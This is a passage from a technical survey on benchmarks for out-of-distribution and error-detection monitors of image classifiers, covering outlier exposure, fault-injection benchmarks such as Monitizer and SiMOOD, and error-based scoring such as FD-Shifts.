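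The variety of training outliers matters more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to 10 classes from CIFAR-100 had an average AUPRC of 78.5%. With 30 classes it reached 85.1%, and further classes barely helped. ID images with added noise were useless as training outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern. This suggests that OD-test's binary classifier failed partly because it was trained on only one outlier dataset at a time. The training method may also have mattered, since *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) finds that a binary classifier can be a strong detector if it shares its training with the main classifier.

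### Doubts about outlier exposure

It is debatable how new the test outliers were. For the CIFAR networks, Hendrycks and colleagues took their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of web images, and removed the CIFAR images. But both CIFAR datasets came from that collection, so other pictures of the same kinds of objects very likely remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore also separate the classes, and for CIFAR they built a set of 597 outlier classes that do not occur in the test data. They found no suitable set for ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC from the softmax baseline's 83.3 to 84.8 but lowered far-OOD AUROC from 90.1 to 89.0.

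More recent results are also mixed. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 97.5 for standard outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.9 for Mahalanobis++, the best monitor without outliers. On ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis++ does better, with 88.1 against 81.6 for standard outlier exposure. The paper's new method, RecOE, learns the typical feature patterns of ID images and outliers separately and reaches 91.1. But the networks fine-tuned with outliers also classified more accurately, at about 76% against 68.7% for the network behind the other monitors, so the outliers may not explain the whole gain. RecOE's performance also depends on which outliers it is trained on. When both the ID data and the training outliers came from ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 80.8, below the 85.8 of standard outlier exposure.

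*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure also reduces a network's classification accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A network trained to have low confidence on unfamiliar images may also have low confidence on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

Networks also tend to overfit to differences in appearance between the ID dataset and the outlier dataset, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The SCOOD benchmark counters this by mixing ID images into the unlabelled outliers, so that a network has to rely on content. Ordinarily, researchers have to carefully remove ID content from the outliers, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes.

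### What current benchmarks allow

OpenOOD takes a middle position on tuning. In the first version, Yang and colleagues tried only five common values per setting and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation outliers. In version 1.5, the tuning and test outliers come from different classes but can come from the same dataset. For CIFAR, the tuning outliers are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and the test includes other Tiny ImageNet classes. Both sets therefore share a source and image preparation, which OD-test would not allow.

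Other benchmarks are closer to OD-test. In one of its tasks, *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) draws three outlier datasets at random for tuning, tests on the rest and repeats this ten times, so the result depends less on a single tuning set. The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is stricter because it requires far-OOD training outliers when the test outliers are near OOD, and vice versa.

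| Gap between tuning or training outliers and test outliers | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Different images from the same dataset | The original ODIN test |
| Different classes, sometimes from the same dataset | OpenOOD version 1.5 |
| Different datasets | OD-test, the medical benchmark |
| Different datasets, one near and one far | The time-series benchmark |
| No outliers before the test | The tuning method of Mondal and colleagues |

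### Which rule suits which deployment

If the same kinds of outliers recur, it makes sense to train and test on them. A plant-disease app, for instance, will probably receive many photographs of soil and hands. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests this approach on plant diseases, in one case by giving the classifier an extra output for OOD images. New images of the same kinds of outliers are then a fair test, but only of how well the monitor detects those kinds. The outliers should also come from the setting where the monitor will be used. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) finds that training on random natural photographs does little to help a detector recognize defects in manufactured goods.

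Developers of a car for public roads need the three-dataset rule because they cannot list everything the car will meet. SMIRK's developers could tune the monitor on traffic cones and test it on other roadside objects. They should look at the worst result as well as the average, since a good average can hide an object that the monitor nearly always accepts. If they use outlier exposure, they should also check that the network still recognises pedestrians in fog.

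Where outliers are unavailable or too sensitive to collect, engineers can treat some of the training classes as OOD, as Mondal and colleagues did. The results are often close to those with OpenOOD's tuning outliers, but not always. On near OOD for CIFAR-10, ASH improved from 75.3 to 78.0, while PLF fell from 89.7 to 86.8. The method also takes a lot of computation, requiring 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 alone. It needs a classifier with several classes, so it would not work for a network like SMIRK's, which detects only pedestrians.

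## The view that a benchmark should generate its own faults

OpenOOD and OD-test take nearly all their outliers from existing image collections, which contain many unfamiliar objects but few camera faults. Collecting faults from a team's own cameras might take years. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues therefore based their 2021 benchmark on fault injection, a standard method in dependability engineering in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a system and check whether its protective mechanisms handle them.

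Generated faults also let a benchmark score more than whether an input is unfamiliar. A stop sign keeps its label under artificial fog, so the benchmark can check whether the network classified it correctly. Engineers can thicken the fog without changing anything else in the image, and they can add it to their own images instead of looking for a suitable public dataset.

### From FARM to image classifiers

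In *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990), Arlat, Aguera and colleagues tested fault-tolerant computers by injecting physical faults into prototypes. Their method, FARM, requires the tester to specify faults, activations, readouts and measures. Arlat also co-wrote the 2021 benchmark, which applies the same scheme to classifiers with monitors.

| Part of FARM | In a computer | In the monitor benchmark |
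|---|---|---|
| Faults | What the tester deliberately breaks | The five kinds of OOD data: novelty, covariate shift, noise, anomalies and adversarial inputs |
| Activations | The work the computer does during the test | The images that the network has to classify |
| Readouts | The observed behaviour | The network's prediction, the monitor's decision and the time they take |
| Measures | Quantities calculated from the readouts | MCC, precision and other metrics |

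The benchmark has three modules. The data module produces the test sets, mostly by transforming ID images. Images of new classes have to come from other sources, since applying a filter to a picture of a stop sign doesn't change the object's class. The execution module runs the network and the monitor on every image and records what both do. The evaluation module contains an oracle, the software testing term for whatever determines if an output is correct, and computes the metrics from the oracle's results.

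In their later survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe building monitor test sets in general as fault injection, even when researchers only merge two public datasets. The 2021 benchmark differs from OpenOOD mainly in how many of its faults it generates itself and how its oracle handles them.

### Two verdicts on every prediction

The oracle evaluates each decision twice. The verdict on OOD detection depends only on where the image came from, while the verdict on the overall outcome depends on whether the network was right.

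| Image | Network | Monitor | Verdict on OOD detection | Verdict on the overall outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Right | Accepts | True negative | True negative |
| ID | Right | Rejects | False positive | False positive |
| ID | Wrong | Accepts | True negative | False negative |
| ID | Wrong | Rejects | False positive | True positive |
| OOD | Right | Accepts | False negative | True negative |
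| OOD | Right | Rejects | True positive | False positive |
| OOD | Wrong | Accepts | False negative | False negative |
| OOD | Wrong | Rejects | True positive | True positive |

Novelties are an exception, because the verdicts on them always agree. The network is always wrong about novelties, so the two rows for OOD images that it gets right never apply.

For other faults they can be far apart. Suppose a test contains 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy traffic signs, and the network reads all the clear ones and 800 of the foggy ones correctly. A monitor that rejects exactly the foggy images is a perfect OOD detector, with an MCC of 1. Judged on the overall outcome, it has 200 true positives, 800 false positives, 1,000 true negatives and no false negatives:

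MCC = (200 × 1,000 − 800 × 0) / √(1,000 × 200 × 1,800 × 1,000) = 0.33

Reporting both numbers lets an engineer see how much useful operation is lost by using the monitor to detect fog. A later paper from the same group, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), argues for scoring monitors only on how well they detect the network's errors, a task it calls out-of-model-scope detection.

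The 2021 benchmark computes MCC and precision at a fixed threshold and measures processing time. The fixed threshold makes the test realistic, because a deployed monitor needs one. It also means that a monitor with a good alarm score gets a bad result if its threshold is poorly chosen.

### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Ferreira and colleagues generated 79 test sets from two ID datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The classifier was LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s. They compared one monitor of each type:

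- ODIN, which uses the network's outputs.
- Outside-the-Box, which uses its hidden layers.
- ALOCC, which uses the input image. It trains two networks against each other on ID images, one to rebuild the images and one to tell rebuilt images from originals.

They concluded that these monitors were "no more accurate than a random monitor", which has an MCC of about 0. They also drew a critical difference diagram, which shows each monitor's average rank over many datasets and marks the differences that are not statistically significant. No monitor was significantly better than the others.

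The monitors also made the whole system perform worse on ordinary GTSRB images, where its MCC fell from 0.96 without a monitor to between 0.50 and 0.64 with one. The network rarely misclassified these images, so nearly all the rejections must have been false alarms.

Monitoring was also slow, taking up roughly 96% of the processing time, which means that adding a monitor makes the system about 25 times slower. The share is so high partly because LeNet is so fast, and a monitor with a fixed running time would take up a smaller share next to a larger network. The share would fall less for ODIN, because it runs the monitored network a second time and computes gradients through it, so its running time grows with the network.

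### Are the monitors really no better than chance?

The results for ODIN look more like a fault in the setup than a weakness of the method. Ferreira and colleagues set its threshold at the lowest confidence score of any training image, so it would accept the whole training set. If scores for new ID images followed the same distribution as scores for the n training images, the chance that a new image would score below all of them would be 1/(n + 1). With tens of thousands of training images, false alarms should be very rare. But ODIN flagged nearly all GTSRB images. Networks are usually a little less confident on images they were not trained on, but that can't explain such an extreme result for a network that classifies the signs so accurately.

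A small mismatch between how the threshold was set and how it was applied could explain the reported pattern. At a temperature of 1,000, ODIN's confidences fall within a very narrow range. With 43 classes, an image whose top raw score leads all others by 20 points gets a confidence of 0.0237, and one with a lead of only 5 points gets 0.0234. If the researchers calculated the threshold with a slightly different temperature or pixel shift, almost every image could fall on the wrong side of it. This is only a guess, but any such error would produce that pattern.

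It would also produce a chance-level MCC. A monitor that rejects everything has no true or false negatives, so the numerator and denominator of the MCC are both 0, and by convention the MCC is set to 0. That happens however well the underlying scores separate ID from OOD images. An AUROC for ODIN would have shown whether the scores or the threshold had failed.

The figures for CIFAR-10 with covariate shift raise a different problem. They include a precision of 0.14 for a monitor that flagged every image. When a monitor flags everything, its precision is simply the prevalence:

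precision = TP / (TP + FP) = positives / all images = 0.14

So only 14% of the images counted as positives. But the paper describes test sets with more OOD than ID images, which should make the precision greater than 0.5. Counting the network's errors as positives would not obviously resolve this, since a LeNet typically misclassifies at least a quarter of even undistorted CIFAR-10 images. This arithmetic from the published tables can't show where the discrepancy arose. Ferreira says in *Safe AI for autonomous vehicles* that the code is public, so other researchers could trace how it labelled the images.

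The lack of a significant winner is also weak evidence, because a test can fail to find a difference either when there is none or when the results vary too much. The 79 datasets are less informative than 79 independent ones, because most are altered versions of the same two image sets, classified by the same type of network.

Ferreira and colleagues give a more cautious account of the 2021 results in their survey. They write that most OOD-based monitors make many mistakes at detecting the network's failures, because some threats cause no error and some ID images do, and they no longer compare the monitors with a random one. Their explanation fits the oracle's two verdicts well and would apply even to a perfectly tuned monitor, but it doesn't explain why ODIN rejected ordinary traffic signs that the network could classify correctly. The experiment is good evidence that these three monitors,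 set up in this way, would have been a poor addition to this classifier, but it shows little about how they would perform with better thresholds.

### Generated and collected faults in Monitizer

Monitizer, a tool by Azeem and colleagues, makes it easier to repeat this kind of test on another network. It generates distorted images and also includes a few collected datasets, which a person has to choose. For a network trained on MNIST, the classes of OOD data are as follows.

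| Origin | Class | Examples for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Perturbation | Changes in brightness or contrast, blur, inverted colours, rotation |
| Generated | Noise | Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) |
| Generated | Wrong prediction | Digits altered by FGSM, a simple adversarial attack |
| Collected | Unseen object | KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), FashionMNIST (clothing) |
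| Collected | Unseen environment | SVHN, where the digits are house numbers in street photographs |
| Collected | New world | CIFAR-10, photographs of textures |

Generated and collected images can both fail to be OOD. A distortion has to be strong enough to turn an ID image into an OOD one, and Azeem and colleagues leave that strength adjustable. Collected images may show a class the network was trained on. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a GTSRB image that a CIFAR-10 network could correctly label as a truck. They would leave it out of the test, whereas OD-test would penalise a monitor for accepting it.

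Monitizer tunes a monitor by random search, grid search or gradient descent, and keeps the settings that best meet the user's goal. Its *Implemented Monitors* lists the settings for each monitor. The softmax baseline has only a threshold, while the Mahalanobis monitor also has a pixel shift, a choice of layers and a weight for each layer. A user with several goals can see how improving one result worsens another. In Azeem and colleagues' experiments, runs took from 105 seconds to about four hours and 40 minutes.

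### Rankings that reverse with the fault

Azeem and colleagues compared the monitors on a small MNIST network. They left out Outside-the-Box, which they call the Box monitor, because it has no single threshold and therefore no AUROC. The table gives some of their results in percent. GradNorm measures how strongly the network's weights would have to change to make its prediction less certain, and treats a large value as a sign of ID data. The Mahalanobis monitor appears twice because its results depended on the processor.

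| OOD data | Softmax | GradNorm | Mahalanobis on a GPU | Mahalanobis on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 61 | 89 | 62 | 55 |
| Blur | 60 | 88 | 28 | 54 |
| Changed contrast | 46 | 20 | 64 | 46 |
| Inverted colours | 56 | 0 | 100 | 12 |
| Rotation | 62 | 79 | 69 | 52 |
| FGSM attack | 92 | 100 | 82 | 61 |
| KMNIST | 82 | 84 | 98 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 0 | 100 | 46 |

On a GPU, GradNorm is the best of the monitors on noise, blur, rotation and adversarial images, but ties with three others for worst on inverted colours. The Mahalanobis monitor is perfect on inverted images and the worst on blurred ones. A benchmark with four kinds of noise and one inversion would therefore favour GradNorm, and one with the reverse mix would favour Mahalanobis. Fault injection gives the designer no basis for deciding how many variants of each fault to include.

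GradNorm's score of 0 means that it scored every inverted image as more familiar than every ordinary digit, which is perfect separation in the wrong direction. This is probably because MNIST digits are white on black, so inversion makes most pixels bright. Bright pixels produce large values in the network and large gradients, which GradNorm treats as signs of familiar data. Reversing its score would not help overall, because it would raise the result on inverted images to 100 but lower the result on Gaussian noise to 11 and on adversarial images to 0.

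### Errors in the measuring tool

Some of the other disagreements between monitors in these results are probably mistakes in the software. Two monitors, Energy and MaxLogit, should give almost the same ranking of images. With raw class scores f_i, MaxLogit uses the largest f_i as its measure of confidence, and Energy uses log Σ exp(f_i). For ten classes,

max f_i ≤ log Σ exp(f_i) ≤ max f_i + 2.3

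so the two are never far apart. Yet Energy has an AUROC of 91 on house numbers and MaxLogit has 9. On adversarial images, they score 94 and 6. In all 12 rows of the full table, the two values add up to 99 or 100, which is what one would expect if one of the scores had the wrong sign. MaxLogit is the likelier culprit, since its results make sense when reversed.

Results for the Gaussian monitor, which models the normal range of each neuron with a bell curve, are further evidence of a reversed sign. In the AUROC table it scores 6 on CIFAR-10. But in a separate test after tuning, it caught 99% of the CIFAR-10 images while rejecting 29% of ID images. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.99 × 0.71 = 0.70, or 70 on the table's scale. Different settings might account for part of the gap, but a reversed sign explains it more simply. The sign for KNN may also be reversed, since it scores 10 or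 less on all four collected datasets in the full table.

They do explain the Mahalanobis results. Calculations on a CPU and a GPU can differ by up to one part in a million. This is normally harmless, but the standard routine they used to estimate the covariance matrix can make the difference enormous. In seven of the 12 rows, a Mahalanobis monitor has the best score on a GPU, and in all seven it loses the lead on a CPU. A monitor that an engineer picked on a workstation could therefore behave very differently on a car's processor.

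A benchmark can use fault injection to catch scoring errors. Before testing monitors on subtle faults, it can give them inputs with an obvious answer, such as a blank image, and run every test on two kinds of hardware. A score with the wrong sign would usually show up at once.

### Tuning for one fault and meeting another

In the tuning experiment, Azeem and colleagues used random search to look for the settings that rejected the most CIFAR-10 images while accepting at least 70% of ordinary MNIST digits. The table shows the percentage of images that each monitor then rejected.

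| Monitor | ID digits | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | Blur | Inverted colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-Box | 9.1 | 0 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Energy | 3.3 | 17 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 28.9 | 99 | 28.6 | 20.1 | 100 |
| ODIN | 16.9 | 2 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 0 |

The Gaussian monitor succeeds on CIFAR-10 and inverted colours, but it does not detect noise or blur. It rejects noisy digits no more often than clean ones, and blurred digits less often. Azeem and colleagues write that it excels on all the classes of OOD data because it rejects the most images in every column, but that includes the ID digits.

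The search also failed to find the best setting for Energy. The goal allowed each monitor to reject up to 30% of ID digits, but Energy rejected only 3.3%. It would have caught more CIFAR-10 images with a lower bar for rejection. The differences between monitors therefore partly reflect luck in the search.

Monitizer tunes on separate images from the same class of faults that it later tests. The CIFAR-10 column is too favourable by the standards of OD-test, while the other columns show what happens with an unexpected fault. Users can get both kinds of result from one run if they don't average them.

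An average would be misleading in any case unless it reflected how often each fault occurs. If p_k is the share of faults that are of type k and d_k is the monitor's detection rate for that type, the overall detection rate is

Σ_k p_k × d_k

The Gaussian monitor detects 60% of faults when blur and colour inversion are equally common, but 24% when 95% of the faults are blur. A fault-injection benchmark can measure d_k, the detection rate for each fault type, but p_k, the share of faults of that type, has to come from maintenance records, weather data or a safety analysis.

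### Faults in combination

A camera can have condensation on its lens while it films through smoke. *SiMOOD*, a tool from the same group as the 2021 benchmark, simulates such combinations by running that benchmark's fault generator in CARLA, a driving simulator. It applies the faults to every frame from a simulated car's camera, so a missed pedestrian can lead to a crash in the simulation.

*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses 15 categories of faults at several strengths, for a total of 175 variants. If any two can occur together and their order matters, there are more than 30,000 pairs. The tool therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most harmful combinations and recombines them to find worse ones. According to the abstract, this reduces the time needed to find a set of hazards at least tenfold.

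Their most useful finding for benchmark design is that combined faults can cause hazards that single ones do not. In one example, the object detector recognised a pedestrian under each of two faults alone but missed the pedestrian under both together, even at a lower strength. A benchmark that applies one fault at a time would rate both as harmless. They tested only one object detector on variations of one driving scenario, and they searched for failures of perception, not of monitors. But the same method could be used to search for combinations that a monitor accepts and the network gets wrong.

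### Whether synthetic faults stand for real ones

The best evidence in favour comes from semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) takes networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes, and tests them on artificial distortions of medium strength and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Networks that did well on the artificial distortions also tended to do well on the real photographs, with a very strong correlation. The correlation was even higher for each network's result on its worst distortion. The paper concludes that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather.

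*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison and also matches individual distortions to the conditions they imitate, such as artificial fog to real fog. These correlations are also positive. Both papers describe the same experiment in nearly the same words, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

The conclusion goes too far for monitors, because a safety argument needs the actual error rate. A correlation shows that two tests rank networks similarly, but not that they give similar scores. If three networks scored 40, 50 and 60 on artificial fog and 20, 30 and 40 on real fog, the correlation would be perfect, yet the artificial test would overstate each network's real-fog score by 20 points.

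Artificial fog may also leave a regular pattern in the pixels that real fog does not, and a monitor could detect that pattern instead of the fog. This shortcut would not help a segmentation network, which still has to find the road, but a monitor only has to detect that the image has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues ran into a similar problem when their network memorised the pattern of the noise used to make training outliers. In Henriksson's tests, simulated fog was perfectly separated from simulated sunshine, perhaps partly because the simulated fog was so uniform.

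A direct check would take fairly little effort. Researchers could fix the thresholds of several monitors, then measure their detection rates on artificial fog and on real foggy photographs of similar roads. If the monitors ranked the same on both, engineers could use generated faults to narrow down the candidates. If the detection rates also matched, engineers could use the rates on generated faults to estimate performance on the road.

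Filters could not generate some faults. Ferreira and colleagues use the term semantic shift for familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes or in unusual situations, such as a truck lying on its side, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images all came from summer. Changing the pixels of an upright truck does not produce an overturned one. A simulator can produce one, but only if someone thinks to include it, and according to the survey, real roads present threats that simulations leave out. No collection of real images covers every threat either. Ferreira and colleagues suggest a thorough safety analysis of the system to find more of the missing cases, which the benchmark's designers can then photograph, stage or simulate.

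## The view that monitors should be scored on catching model errors

The 2021 fault-injection benchmark recorded both whether the network was right and whether the image was unfamiliar. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, two of whom worked on that benchmark, argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should be scored only on catching the network's errors.

Proponents of this view reason that a monitor exists to stop wrong predictions before they cause harm. OOD detection substitutes for this task on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Either half of that assumption can be false, since a network trained on clear-weather images may read one stop sign correctly through fog and misread another in clear weather.

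Researchers scored monitors on catching errors before Guérin and colleagues proposed that error scoring should replace OOD scoring. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting OOD images as two related problems. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the network's neurons show a pattern that never occurred in training. The monitor raised an alarm for 4.58% of images of ordinary traffic signs, and the network misclassified 54.54% of the flagged images.

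### Model scope and the two perfect monitors

Let f(x) be the network's answer for an input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. The model scope of f is the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection is the task of rejecting everything else. If 1 means "reject" and 0 means "accept", the perfect OMS monitor is

m_f\*(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise

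The perfect OOD monitor has the same form, but D_ID, the set of all inputs from the same distribution as the training data, takes the place of the model scope:

m\*(x) = 0 if x is in D_ID, and 1 otherwise

Only the OMS definition refers to the network f, so retraining f can change which alarms are correct under OMS. Researchers can use the same monitors for OMS and OOD detection, since the two differ only in how they score those monitors.

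Guérin and colleagues also object that D_ID has no clear boundary. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. OOD could start at any point in that sequence. Asking people to label the images doesn't help much, because images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for the network.

### What a perfect OOD detector misses

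Suppose a test contains 10,000 ID images, on which the network is 90% accurate, and 10,000 novelties. The network makes 1,000 errors on the ID images and 10,000 on the novelties. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the novelties and nothing else, so it misses the 1,000 errors on ID images and has an error recall of 10,000 / 11,000, or 91%. Error recall falls as novelties become rarer. With only 100 of them, the same detector would catch 100 of 1,100 errors, or 9%.

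Under covariate shift, a perfect OOD detector also rejects correct predictions. The table applies the ResNet-34 accuracies to a test with 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 OOD images.

| OOD images | Network's accuracy on them | Errors in the whole test | Errors caught | Error recall | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 80.4% | 2,590 | 1,960 | 0.76 | 8,040 |
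| Brightness × 3 | 55.2% | 5,110 | 4,480 | 0.88 | 5,520 |
| Brightness × 4 | 37.9% | 6,840 | 6,210 | 0.91 | 3,790 |
| New classes | 0% | 10,630 | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0 |

Guérin and colleagues built 27 OOD datasets to see how large the gap is in practice. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with three sets of novelties, three covariate shifts and three adversarial attacks. With two architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the ID and OOD labels as its output. Its median error recall was below 0.93 for novelties, and it did worse for covariate shift and adversarial attacks.

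The figure for novelties reflects the networks more than OOD detection. If the ID and novelty sets are equally large, a perfect OOD detector has an error recall of 1 / (2 − accuracy). *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) used the same pretrained networks and lists accuracies from 73% on CIFAR-100 to 93% on CIFAR-10, which give recalls from 0.79 to 0.93. With a network that is 99% accurate, the recall would be 0.99.

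### Six monitors under both kinds of scoring

Real monitors are far from perfect, so it also matters whether OOD scoring picks out the best one. Guérin and colleagues compared the softmax baseline, Energy, Mahalanobis, Outside-the-Box and two versions of ReAct, which clips extreme values in the last hidden layer before another monitor computes its score. For each pair of monitors, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one consistently beat the other across the 54 scenarios.

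The comparisons between monitors changed depending on whether they were scored on catching model errors or on detecting OOD images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was easiest to see with error scoring. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick one that is not the best at catching errors.

Some of the differences may come from the thresholds. Outside-the-Box needs none, but the other five monitors used the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 can favour a monitor that rejects everything. In the example with 11,000 errors among 20,000 images, such a monitor has a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. When Dang and colleagues later tuned thresholds by F1, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments.

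The paper also suggests leaving images the network misclassifies out of the data used to fit the monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers, and a single outlier can greatly enlarge a box in Outside-the-Box. Leaving them out raised the mean error recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent across the scenarios. Henzinger and colleagues had already built their boxes this way, and the experiment tested only Outside-the-Box.

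### The right alarm depends on the network

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose the same labels as Guérin's group and show how they relate to the older rules.

| Image | Reject all OOD data | Reject only new classes | Reject errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, network right | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ID, network wrong | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Covariate shift, network right | Reject | Accept | Accept |
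| Covariate shift, network wrong | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| New class | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Henriksson's group requires a monitor to reject all OOD data, while OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting requires it to reject only new classes. The first rule would match error scoring if the network were always right on ID images and always wrong on shifted ones, and the second would match it if the network were always right on both.

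Real networks are in between, and their accuracy varies. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other artistic styles, a standard ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, was right 60.6%. Rejecting all these images would discard many correct predictions, and accepting them all would let through many errors.

Averly and Chao also suggest a better way to set thresholds. Researchers usually choose the threshold that accepts 95% of all ID images, including those the network misclassifies. Averly and Chao would instead accept 95% of the correctly classified ones, which allows a higher confidence threshold. With this change, every monitor in the study rejected more new-class images, and the softmax baseline improved most. The monitors also rejected more ID images, but the network had misclassified most of these additional images.

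### FD-Shifts

The largest test of error scoring is FD-Shifts, which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues introduced in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They noticed that researchers in four fields say they aim to catch a classifier's failures but rarely compare their methods across fields. Most of these fields test only on ordinary in-distribution images. OOD detection researchers test only on new classes, using labels that don't record whether the classifier was right.

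FD-Shifts has six ID datasets, including wildlife photographs, medical tissue images and the two CIFAR sets. Depending on the dataset, the test images are ordinary, corrupted (15 types of corruption at five strengths), from new classes, or from sub-classes missing from training, such as a new species of ape. The main metric is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

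Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because some monitors change the classifier they watch, and therefore the errors they have to find. A method that makes the classifier worse might get a better AUROC by adding errors that are easy to catch. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the classifier's confidence in the correct class, separated errors from correct predictions better than a softmax monitor with Monte Carlo dropout. That monitor averages the confidence over many runs with some neurons randomly switched off. But the dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the system with dropout let fewer errors through, with an AURC (times 1,000) of 67.0 against 72.7 for ConfidNet.

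The next table gives AURC times 1,000 for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as ID data. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the number of errors differs between tests.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unfamiliar sub-classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
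| New classes from SVHN | 456 | 470 |

This pattern is typical of the study. OOD methods often did best on new classes, but softmax baselines did better on most other tests, and no published method beat them across the whole range of tests. However, one of these baselines used dropout and took 50 runs per image, which would be a lot of computation for a monitor in a car.

Rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the softmax monitor's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9 to 94.9.

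FD-Shifts doesn't fully adopt the rule of Guérin's group. When it tests new classes, it leaves out the ID images that the classifier got wrong, to measure only how well a monitor detects the new classes. A monitor that accepts the classifier's errors on ID images therefore isn't penalized in that test, though it is in the others.

AURC has critics too, including some of the people who built FD-Shifts. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that a few very confident errors can dominate AURC. With one error among ten predictions, AURC is 0.29 if the error has the highest confidence and 0.19 if it has the second highest. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones, which gives 0.10 and 0.09 in the same two cases. Switching to AUGRC changed the top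 three of 13 methods on five of the six datasets, so FD-Shifts is weak evidence for the exact order of the leading methods.

### How a benchmark can reward trust in mistakes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, explain why a monitor can do well under one kind of scoring and badly under the other. They collected 31,807 images from 637 classes that are not in ImageNet-1K but look similar in style, and checked them by hand to remove familiar objects. They then compared nine monitors on 13 networks.

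MaxLogit narrowly beat the softmax baseline at detecting the new classes, with an average AUROC of 80.5 against 79.8, but lost at detecting errors, with 84.1 against 86.9. New-class images count as positives in both tests, and the two monitors ranked them almost identically. MaxLogit's advantage at detecting new classes came from ID images that the network had misclassified, which it rated as more trustworthy than softmax did. This raises the score on an OOD benchmark because the images are ID, but a monitor meant to stop errors should flag them.

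### The case for keeping OOD labels

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a correct answer on unfamiliar input may be luck. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that many models struggle to extrapolate beyond their training data. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that a network may fail on inputs far from any training data. On this view, a monitor is right to reject such an input even if the network classifies it correctly, because nobody had good reason to trust the answer.

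To estimate roughly how much luck matters, suppose that on the brightest CIFAR-10 images the network either recognises the object or guesses among ten classes. An accuracy of 37.9% would then mean that it recognised 3,100 of 10,000 objects and guessed 690 of the other 6,900 correctly. A monitor that rejected every guess would still have a precision of 0.90 for errors on these images, so lucky guesses would lower its precision only a little. But with only two classes, half the guesses would be right and the precision would be 0.50. The objection is therefore more serious for a network like SMIRK's, which only decides whether an object is a pedestrian.

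Another advantage of OOD labels is that they don't depend on one network. An image of a new class keeps its label after a software update, but error labels have to be computed again. Researchers who test on different networks also have different error labels, which makes their results harder to compare. Fixed labels only partly solve this, since monitors' OOD results also vary a lot between networks, as ODIN's did. And an engineer needs to know how the monitor works with the specific network in the car.

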